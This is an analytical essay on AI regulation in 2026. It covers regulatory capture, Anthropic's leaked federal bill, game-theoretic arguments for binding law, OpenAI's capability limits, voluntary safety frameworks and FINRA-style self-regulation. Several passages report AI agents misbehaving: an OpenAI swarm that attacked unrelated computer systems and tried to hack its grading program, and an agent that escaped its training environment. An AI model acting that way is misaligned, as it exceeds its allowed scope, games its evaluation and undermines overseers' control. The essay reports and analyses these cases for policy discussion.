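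Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, overlapped on 44, and chose no mechanisms in common for 35. They then discussed the differences and dropped any label they could not agree on. This removed plain mistakes, but agreement after a discussion is weaker evidence than agreement before it, because each reader has heard the other's reasons. The final count was 249 instances of the mechanisms. The most common was influence on debate and research, followed by elusion of law. Eleven of the Reuters articles contained no mechanism.

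The count depends heavily on where the articles came from. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers had collected themselves, but only 3% of those from Reuters. The 40% is unsurprising because the researchers had collected those articles for their relevance to capture. The 3% is probably misleading too, since lobbyists work in private and reporters seldom see them. Interviewees named advocacy as important in 13 of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews. News coverage is a better guide to what companies argue in public than to what they do in private.

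Much of what the researchers counted also fits the term "capture" only loosely. A company that ignores copyright law may have done wrong, but it hasn't changed the law. Under the two-part definition, lobbying counts only if it leads to a policy that harms the public, and the researchers did not measure outcomes. They acknowledge this and say they did not try to quantify how much capture occurs. Their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency therefore goes well beyond their data.

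Their most useful result is a classification of the arguments against regulation. They found at least one such argument in 49 of the 100 articles and sorted the arguments into 11 groups. The most common were claims that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), claims that it is red tape (15), and appeals to the national interest. Arguments about competitiveness appeared in 12 articles, and in eight of those the coders also found a government adopting the industry's framing.

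None of the 11 is the danger of human extinction, although one of the periods included the British summit, where that danger was a main subject. If talk of extinction were the industry's main argument against regulation, as Kayser-Bril believes, one would expect it on the list. In these articles, companies mostly resisted rules with the economic arguments that any industry uses.

It is harder to establish whether those arguments changed policy. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes a "narrative attack" on regulation and "a total reversal in the US federal stance". The federal stance did reverse, but the United States also changed presidents in January 2025, and the new administration might have dropped its predecessor's AI policy regardless of what the companies said.

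### Safety research as a reason to wait

Yew and Judge examine a subtler possibility, that safety work can itself hold off binding law. They borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 work on file-sharing software. Some technologies help a company avoid an existing law, while others help it change future law. They put safety evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous capabilities, in the second group.

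Critics of industry influence describe a loop. Developers publish safety frameworks that promise stronger safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of capability. They present their tests as rigorous enough to detect when that happens, which makes voluntary commitments look adequate. But when a legislature proposes binding requirements, the companies point out that the science of testing is young. OpenAI called it "nascent" in a 2023 submission to the US government. In 2024 Amodei used the same word when discussing SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed, and said this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". More research then follows, some of it funded by the companies, and makes the voluntary system look more scientific.

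The two claims do not strictly conflict. A smoke detector that sometimes fails is still worth installing, but a legislator might reasonably hesitate to write its exact design into law. Yew and Judge make a point about effects, and do not claim that the tests are useless or that the companies are insincere. They show mainly that companies made the argument, and offer less evidence that it decided the outcome.

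Their evidence on open-source models is stronger, because there is at least a request followed by a rule that resembles it. In response to an early draft of the AI Act, Google told the EU that the law should exempt open-source software, which it called critical to innovation. The final Act exempts such software, though not for high-risk systems and some other uses.

If a company honestly wants to delay rules because it is "too early" for them, it should drop that argument as the science improves. Anthropic's position did change, and by June 2026 the company was asking Congress to make outside testing compulsory. That is hard to explain if its only aim was to avoid binding law. Its proposals for the content of that law became clearer in October.

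### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. A company spokesperson told Politico that the draft represented the proposals in Anthropic's June framework. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes the spokesperson as adding, "These are sensible policies we believe Congress should act on."

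Sacks attacked the bill for covering too many companies, while safety advocates argued that it was too lenient on the companies it did cover. The advocates objected mainly to three parts of the bill.

Under the bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the department. But Hashim (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill set no standards or licensing requirements for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

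Under the bill, the government could block a release only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for the order and make its own detailed case. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator. It would also have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, noted that the bill did not require the court to weigh the harm of not blocking the model.

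Anthropic's bill would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier AI, but not those on child safety or civil rights. The FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan House bill that critics compared it to, is similar in this respect. But Hashim says Anthropic's bill, unlike the FRONTIER Act, would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

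These parts weaken one another. Suppose, using invented figures, that an evaluator has an 80% chance of noticing a dangerous model, the department has a 60% chance of going to court over it, and the court has a 60% chance of agreeing in time. The chance of stopping the model is then 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 29%. A lenient evaluator would lower the first figure, and a heavy burden of proof would lower the other two, since officials seldom bring cases they expect to lose. If this process failed to stop the model, the states could not make up for the failure.

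The department also could not fix the weaknesses as it learned more. Hashim writes that the bill never allows it to set standards for evaluators or to define what counts as a safe model, so any improvement would need another act of Congress. This feature is the hardest to reconcile with Anthropic's reasoning, because if the science is too young for detailed rules, a law should let somebody add the details later.

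The bill improved on the FRONTIER Act in some respects. Hashim credits it with good provisions on company security and with ways of handling models that escape containment or automate AI research. Compulsory evaluation would also be a gain over having no federal law. Whether the bill would be a net gain depends on how much the country would lose by giving up the state laws.

### The company's defense

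Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics in a long post. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces much of it, with his objections, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino explained that congressional offices had wanted to see what the June framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some things the company would eventually like to become law.

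He made a concession on preemption by promising to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic called its original wording "not precise enough". The company had said since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard.

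Cimino argued that the power to block a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. Anthropic had recent reason to worry, because the Commerce Department had issued an order against it in June. Cimino compared the court procedure to the way the government deals with urgent dangers in workplaces. Mowshowitz replied that under workplace safety law, officials can get a temporary court order without notifying the employer. He would have the government take a dangerous model down first and argue afterward, because some mistakes with frontier AI could be permanent.

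Cimino also said that the bill would leave the government's national security powers and export controls in place. Stanciuc, however, describes the draft as letting only the Commerce Department suspend a model, and only through a court. If Cimino is right, the government could still do what it did in June, but if the restriction is as broad as it sounds, the bill would take away the one tool that officials had used.

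His defense of the risk threshold is accurate but incomplete. The figures of $1 billion and 50 people do come from California law, where they help define the risks that a developer must assess and report. Anthropic's draft gave them much more weight by making them part of what the government must prove before it can stop a release.

On 7 December Amodei said he had not read the text. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, his team had written it after requests from some congressional offices, and he described it as short of a formal bill. He acknowledged mistakes and said the team had gone beyond its intended task.

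This is some evidence about Amodei's intentions, but weaker evidence about the company's. Anthropic's spokesperson had endorsed the bill in October as sensible policy, and a company lobbies through its staff whether or not the chief executive reads the drafts. The account also shows how a company can influence legislation without applying pressure. Congressional offices that lacked the expertise to write a frontier AI bill asked a frontier AI company for one, and any office that started from that text would have inherited the company's choices about evaluators and courts.

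### Whether this is capture

Carpenter proposed a demanding standard of proof in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), a book he edited with David Moss. Someone who alleges capture must say what the public interest requires, in a form that evidence could refute. They must show that policy moved away from the public interest and toward what the industry wanted. They must also show that the industry intended this shift and acted in a way that plausibly caused it.

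To define the public interest, critics can use Anthropic's own test, that a federal law should override state safety laws only if it is very strong. This avoids the argument over whose goals should count, though people who want no regulation would reject the test. Evidence could also refute the charge that the draft failed it, for example by showing that courts grant emergency orders within hours and that self-certified evaluators in other industries catch serious faults. Critics could therefore meet this part of Carpenter's standard, but they have argued their case only from the draft's text.

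The second part is not met, because Congress has not passed the bill, and the draft was already losing support within days of its publication. Anthropic's text was arguably weaker than its June plan suggested, since a government that can block a model itself has more power than one that can only ask a judge to block it. But the public has not yet lost anything from this change, because it was made to a proposal.

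On the third part, the evidence of action is excellent. Anthropic confirmed that it wrote the draft and gave it to lawmakers, which is more than outsiders usually learn about lobbying. The company's intention is less clear. Hashim thinks business interests won out over safety, and the instruction to weigh harm to the developer supports that reading. Fear of an arbitrary executive would explain the court procedure about as well, but it would not explain why evaluators needed no license, since licensing private evaluators would not give the president power to block anything. Policy has not changed, so the company has not yet caused a change in it.

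The leaked bill is therefore good evidence that a company that asks for strong rules may draft weak ones, but it does not prove capture. The open-source exemption in the AI Act comes closer, because the policy exists and a company asked for it in writing. Proof would also require showing that the company's request led to the exemption, which many others also wanted, and that the exemption left the public worse off.

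Carpenter's standard is hardest to meet when no law passes. Researchers can compare a weakened bill with its earlier drafts, but a bill that never comes to a vote may have failed because of lobbying, a crowded calendar or a lack of interest, and the legislators involved have little reason to say which.

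## The developers' case for being bound by law

A company that drafts a weak bill may still be right that the country needs a strong one. The developers' argument for binding law runs roughly as follows:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI, whatever any one company decides.
2. The danger depends on who builds it and how, so the world is safer with careful companies at the frontier.
3. A careful company that slows down alone loses ground to less careful ones.
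4. Only a law can make all of them slow down together.

Amodei has argued this at the greatest length, in essays from June, September and November 2026. None of the four claims depends on his honesty, so a reader who distrusts him can still check them.

### Whether powerful AI will arrive anyway

In his November essay, Amodei recalls people asking whether AI's benefits were worth its risks, as though the chance of disaster were fixed. He thought developers could change that chance through safeguards, tests and a willingness to hold a model back. But even a careful developer adds some risk, so he also has to show that not building AI would do little good. He calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because AI could bring great benefits and because authoritarian states must not build it first.

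A pause may look infeasible partly because everyone who could pause expects the others to continue. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, Lifland (2026) proposes that the United States test this expectation. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. It would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to build superintelligence regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

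Amodei's own China policy lends this objection some support. He wants to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off its remote access to data centers, and stop its companies from copying American models through distillation. If those measures can hold back a country with China's resources, governments have more control over when powerful AI arrives than "anyway" implies. Still, export controls only have to delay one country, while a pause would have to hold in every country with enough chips for as long as the safety research took, which Lifland expects to be many years.

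### Whether a careful leader improves the others

Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top". Anthropic would show that a responsible practice is possible, and competition would then push other companies to adopt it. He does not use the phrase to mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many of the people Anthropic hires choose it because of some safety practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect. On 12 September, for example, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Altman replied in a post that day that OpenAI would do the same (reproduced in *Pacing the frontier*, Reece,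 2026).

Amodei concedes that a company is best able to raise its rivals' safety standards when it is in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is therefore drawing its rivals into two races, since a rival that copies its safety practices also tries to match its models. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, and especially since Amodei admits that a company in second place can also raise others' standards.

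Amodei's claim that Anthropic's record validates the strategy is very hard to test, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the company. Outsiders can see which practices spread, however. Hosting a few outside testers costs a developer far less than holding back a model for months. The race to the top may therefore spread cheap precautions well but expensive ones poorly, which would be a reason to require the expensive ones by law.

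### Why slowing down alone is costly

Suppose that two developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets 10 units of whatever it values. A company that races while the other slows down takes 4 units of business from it. Each company that races also makes a disaster likelier, at an expected cost of 3 units to both companies. With these invented numbers, the results are:

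| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 3, B gets 11 |
| **A races** | A gets 11, B gets 3 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If B slows down, A gets 11 by racing and 10 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B. They therefore both race and get 4 each, although each would get 10 if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

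Now suppose a law fines any company 2 units for racing. Racing then earns A 9 units instead of 11 if B slows down, and 2 instead of 4 if B races. A does better by slowing down in both cases, and so does B, so both slow down, nobody pays the fine, and each company ends up with 10. A company can therefore have a selfish reason to ask for a law that could punish it.

The fine works only if somebody catches offenders. If a regulator detected one violation in four, the fine would have to exceed 4 units to outweigh the 1 unit a company gains by racing. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) accordingly treats embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

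The table includes only the companies' own gains and losses. Most victims of a catastrophe would be other people, so a pace that suits both companies could still be too fast for the public. The dilemma disappears if the companies fear the danger enough. For example, if each company that raced lowered both companies' payoffs by 5 units because of the added danger, neither would gain by racing and each would slow down without a law. A developer that keeps racing may sincerely fear a disaster, but it either fears falling behind more or thinks its own racing adds little to the danger.

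### What the companies and their employees have done

In July, employees of several frontier developers described the same pressure in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that companies and countries face "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that the signers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The number of signers later rose to 1,171.

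The signers asked for the ability to slow down, which someone could support without wanting to use it yet. They included senior figures such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. John Schulman, the chief scientist of another developer, Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing mechanisms for slowing down before the government got involved.

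*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of the four biggest developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours in September. This is what we would expect from the table, since each company prefers slowing down together to racing together. But a company that planned to race would also have endorsed a slower pace, because doing so publicly required no sacrifice.

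Some developers have also slowed down alone, which seems to contradict the argument. OpenAI says it suspended work on its strongest models in September, after an agent escaped from its closed training environment. Constantin quotes the company as saying the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, by six weeks, until January at the earliest. It also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic has committed to using it for safety and security work but not to make later models more capable.

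Competition evidently leaves room for some restraint. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced these steps. Investors may have thought the delays trivial or welcomed the prospect of rules, so one morning's trading is weak evidence about the cost of slowing down. The length of the wait is better evidence, since Amodei wants the law to impose 60 to 90 days on everyone, but his own company accepted about a fifth of that. He calls the company's measures experiments, which it can end if a competitor pulls ahead.

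### Amodei's proposals from June to November

Amodei's June plan, modeled on aircraft certification, focused on which models could be released to the public. It allowed private organizations to test the models if the government authorized and inspected them. Amodei wrote that AI resembled cars, airplanes or drugs, but might later resemble the nuclear materials used in weapons and need stricter rules.

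By September he also wanted to control the speed of development, and gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet.

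He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he estimated that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His September plan had three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among developers in democratic countries with government support, and an attempt to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

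On 30 November he proposed five principles for a federal law:

- **Risk assessments.** A company would assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test every frontier model. The government could block its release, its training or its use inside the company.
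- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could make the wait considerably longer.
- **Pacing.** The government could stop the training or deployment of models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

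Covering internal use is a large change. A model can help build its successor for months before any customer sees it, and a rule that takes effect only at release would not apply to that work.

The principles are also much stronger than the bill Anthropic circulated in October. Amodei now asked for licensed testers, and for an administrative process with clear rules to prevent arbitrary decisions, instead of a court order. He also wanted states to remain free to go further in most areas, and said that complying with the law should not shield a company from lawsuits. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei wanted legal requirements because "the defection of one company" is enough to endanger the public, even if most developers operate safely.

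Lifland fully supports risk assessments, mandatory testing and embedded evaluators. He expects disputes over which models to block, because the science of risk assessment is still too weak to settle them. He prefers those disputes to letting companies judge their own products.

The AI Futures Project also estimated how long the waits would delay AI development. If the 60 to 90 day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if maintained throughout, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. These are the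 middle values of very wide ranges, and they come from a model of a process that nobody has yet observed from start to finish.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He is comparing the delay with Anthropic's lead, while Lifland is comparing it with the time until AI becomes dangerous. But if six weeks without pretraining sets the company back only a few days, it probably shortens the lead only a little.

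### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI's proposal, published on the same day, aims to limit how far AI's capabilities exceed people's, whereas Amodei wants time for safety work to catch up with those capabilities. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, one with the goals its developers intended, if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient.

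OpenAI agrees that cautious companies need protection from faster rivals. But Faisal (2026) points out in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that OpenAI's text does not mention a role for government. A promise without a penalty does not change the companies' payoffs, so each would still gain by breaking it.

Companies could keep an agreement without outside enforcement if they faced the same choice again and again. A company that cheated would gain 1 unit once, then lose 6 in every later round if its rival stopped cooperating. That threat works only if the rival notices the cheating in time to respond. Recursive self-improvement makes this doubtful, because a company that broke the agreement might gain a lead that nobody could reverse.

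The companies would also need to agree on how to measure capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower scores are better. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Pachocki suggested a first limit that developers would not cross until they had, for example, a better way to monitor what models are thinking.

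Perplexity scores are hard to compare because companies divide text into pieces, called tokens, in different ways. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes Anthropic's scores look better. Suppose two models both have an average error of 3 units per word. If the first averages 1.2 tokens per word and the second averages 1.5, their errors per token are 2.5 and 2. The second model would reach a shared limit sooner although it is no more capable. Scoring errors per character would mostly solve this.

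Developers also improve models after pretraining, which is a harder problem. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that open-weight models with the same perplexity gained capability about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models did (plausible range 35% to 75%). Ivanov doubts anyone can assume that leading closed models behave the same way, but if they do, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Capability would keep rising under the cap, so OpenAI would need other measurements to enforce the limit it describes.

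### Whether an American law would be enough

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them, yet in September he wanted an extra year or two for safety research. Even under a perfectly enforced American law, those companies could not take that much extra time without losing their lead, unless the lead grew. He relies on export controls and better security to widen it.

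Lifland thinks the plan is too weak. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland expects that this would require many years of slower development, far longer than any American lead, and therefore probably an international deal. Amodei says little in November about an agreement with China.

This is a weak argument against passing a domestic law, though a good one for not relying on that law alone. American developers are racing one another as well as China, and a law could keep the race among them from using up their lead over China. It would also help in negotiations, because a government that cannot slow down its own companies has little to offer China in return for restraint. Evaluators already working inside those companies would make an American promise easier to verify.

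### Why the leading company should set the pace

Karpf believes that Amodei means what he says, unlike Altman or Musk. But Karpf objects that Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise them if they got in its way. He also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. The sale went ahead in November, less than two weeks before the second essay.

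The share sale is weak evidence about whether the company's leaders sincerely fear AI, because a company that expects its rivals to keep racing needs money however frightened its leaders are. It is better evidence about the company's priorities, and a public company has more shareholders who would lose money if AI development slowed.

Whatever Amodei's motives, the requirements in the five principles only partly support Karpf's argument. Anthropic already assesses its models' risks and admits embedded evaluators, so making these compulsory would mainly burden its competitors. The proposed waiting period, however, is four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted and would cost it much more.

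Whether the wait would also protect the leading company's lead depends on how Congress wrote the rule. If every company had to wait after each big improvement on its own previous model, all would lose the same amount of time and their order would stay the same. If only models that advanced the industry's frontier triggered the wait, a challenger could keep working while the leader waited.

Karpf also accused Amodei of wanting the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. That was debatable in September, because Amodei had asked in June for a federal power to block models, and he rejected self-regulation as a complete solution in his November essay. Karpf would rather start with the Federal Trade Commission. He cites its former head, Lina Khan, who argues that the agency could already be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for the harm they cause. Officials could do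 this without waiting for Congress or for a developer's suggestions. But such cases usually come after somebody has been hurt, whereas a waiting period applies before anyone outside the company has used the model.

The power to lengthen the wait may matter more than the initial 60 to 90 days. If Congress gave that power to an agency with enough staff and technical knowledge to use it, Anthropic would not control later increases, even though it proposed the initial length.

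## The case for industry self-regulation, with or without a supervisor

An agency able to slow down AI development would need staff who understand frontier models, and most people who do already work for the developers. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, points out that much of what they know is either a trade secret or learned on the job. Government pay scales make these people hard to hire. Rules also go out of date quickly. Thomas thinks that rules suited to GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4. Congress has passed no frontier AI law since Altman first asked for one in May 2023.

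Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, objects to a central agency mainly because lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, whose incomes AI threatens, would lobby it. They are among the strongest interest groups in American politics, and an agency with power over every frontier model would give them all a single body to lobby. They might ask, for instance, that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with their work. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts in the open. Writing a year before the chief executives published their plans, he worried less about AI companies capturing the agency, because technology companies had seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out.

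This is a good argument against a general AI regulator, but it is weaker against an agency allowed to consider only a few catastrophic risks, since a law firm would have little to ask of it. Ball's own scheme also relies on limiting the regulator, since it includes a government commission with deliberately narrow powers.

His practical objections are harder to answer. The Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips has had support from both parties, but Ball writes that it still lacks money and uses outdated computer systems. Companies may also hesitate to share sensitive information with an agency that could use it against them, and antitrust law makes sharing it directly with rivals risky. A private body could act as a go-between, as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, already does to some extent. Ball does not consider hiring a particular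 weakness of government, because the British and American AI safety institutes had by most accounts found good people.

### Safety frameworks and the White House accord

In the purely voluntary form of self-regulation, each developer writes its own rules and usually publishes them as a safety framework. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It required the company to add stronger safeguards against misuse and theft of a model if, for example, the model became able to help people make biological weapons. By early 2026, 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

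These documents had effects. In a post on the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) says the first version led it to develop better filters for dangerous requests and answers. California, New York and the EU later began to require developers to publish frameworks of this kind. Companies had tried the idea for a couple of years before legislatures adopted it, which is how self-regulation is supposed to help.

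The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, applies the voluntary approach to the whole industry. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official term for AI.) The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should establish:

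- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work, and both the internal teams and the outside auditor report to it.

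Each layer can catch mistakes in the one before, but the company's board makes the final decision. The accord has no penalty and no enforcer, so if a board committee read an alarming audit and did nothing, the company would break its promise without breaking any rule. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

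On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, someone inside OpenAI had already done what the accord's second layer is meant to do, without effect. Under the accord, the board committee is supposed to make managers fix the problems auditors find. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

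### What happened to earlier promises

The companies had made promises at the White House before. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

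Wang and colleagues could score only what companies had disclosed, so a company that scored zero on security may have had protections it had good reasons to keep quiet about. The top scorer's agents were attacking outside computer systems a year later, so a high score doesn't prove that a company is safe. The scores show that outsiders often could not tell whether a company had kept its word, which makes it hard even to embarrass a company into compliance.

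Anthropic's promise to pause was more specific. In its policy, the company had committed not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026 and gave several reasons.

One reason was that Anthropic's tests were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. The company also found the federal government more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And it doubted that any company could meet the strictest requirements alone, citing a report by the research organization RAND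 that called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

Competition mattered too. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and Anthropic knew about it when it made the promise. The second version of its policy, from 2024, already had a footnote that let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. The footnote in the first version covered only an extreme emergency.

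Williams and Freund had thought a pause unlikely even before the change, and they note that this escape clause already made the promise conditional. But they fault Anthropic for not correcting the many people who had taken the promise as binding. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments and that some now considered all such promises by AI companies worthless.

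The old policy's design was also flawed because it let Anthropic judge for itself whether a model had reached a dangerous level. Finding that a model had reached that level could have forced the company to stop work, so, as Williams and Freund note, it had a reason to find otherwise. Any framework that a company both writes and applies will have this problem, and it gets worse as the promised safeguards become more expensive.

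The new policy kept the existing safeguards and added a list of public but nonbinding safety goals. It also introduced a risk report every three to six months, which covers internal models as well if they pose significant extra risk. Anthropic promised to try to match a competitor's better safeguards if it could do so at a similar cost. Outside review of the risk reports is required only in narrow circumstances, so Williams and Freund conclude that the company will mostly be "grading its own homework". They still came to prefer the new policy because they would rather a company admit its limits than maintain a promise it won't fulfill.

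That seems right as a judgment of Anthropic, but it exposes a serious weakness in voluntary rules. The company with the most developed framework withdrew its most demanding promise before having to keep it. It later delayed a training run by six weeks, although its policy no longer promised a pause. A developer may restrain itself without a promise, but neither the public nor its competitors can rely on that.

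The frameworks change quickly, as supporters of self-regulation say they should. Anthropic revised its policy three more times by the end of May. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its framework's definitions of dangerous capabilities and added a new kind of capability level the following April. But a company can also loosen its rules within weeks, without outside approval.

### How FINRA works

Supervised self-regulation keeps the industry's expertise but makes it harder for a company to leave or to change the rules on its own. Congress has used this arrangement in finance since 1934. FINRA, which Hassabis took as his model, oversees more than 3,000 brokerages. A brokerage must join to trade securities for the public, so one that dislikes the rules can't leave and continue that business.

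FINRA writes those rules, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can reject them. Thomas describes two tracks for changing them. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, but the public can comment and the SEC can reverse them for the next 60 days. Larger changes take effect only after public comment and SEC approval, which often takes a few months. That is slower than a company editing its own policy but much faster than Congress passing a law.

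Brokerages pay the fees that fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's. FINRA inspects and investigates its members and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. A member can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC also requires most of FINRA's directors to come from outside the industry.

Some of these safeguards exist because earlier ones failed. In 1994, when American share prices moved in eighths of a dollar, researchers noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq exchange avoided prices ending in odd eighths, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at their customers' expense. The brokerages' own regulator, FINRA's predecessor, had not stopped this, and the SEC responded by requiring more outsiders on governing boards. FINRA created a whistleblower office after Bernie Madoff's fraud. Thomas takes these reforms as a sign that this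 form of regulation can improve. They also show that a supervisor may not discover where members have too much influence until there is a scandal.

### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis's plan would begin without FINRA's most important feature, compulsory membership. Its first stage resembles an executive order Trump had already signed in June, which provided for voluntary federal vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month (Newsday, 2026). The new body would mainly add money and staff to that arrangement. Hassabis wants industry to provide most of the funding, enough to pay for leading researchers and large amounts of computing power. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

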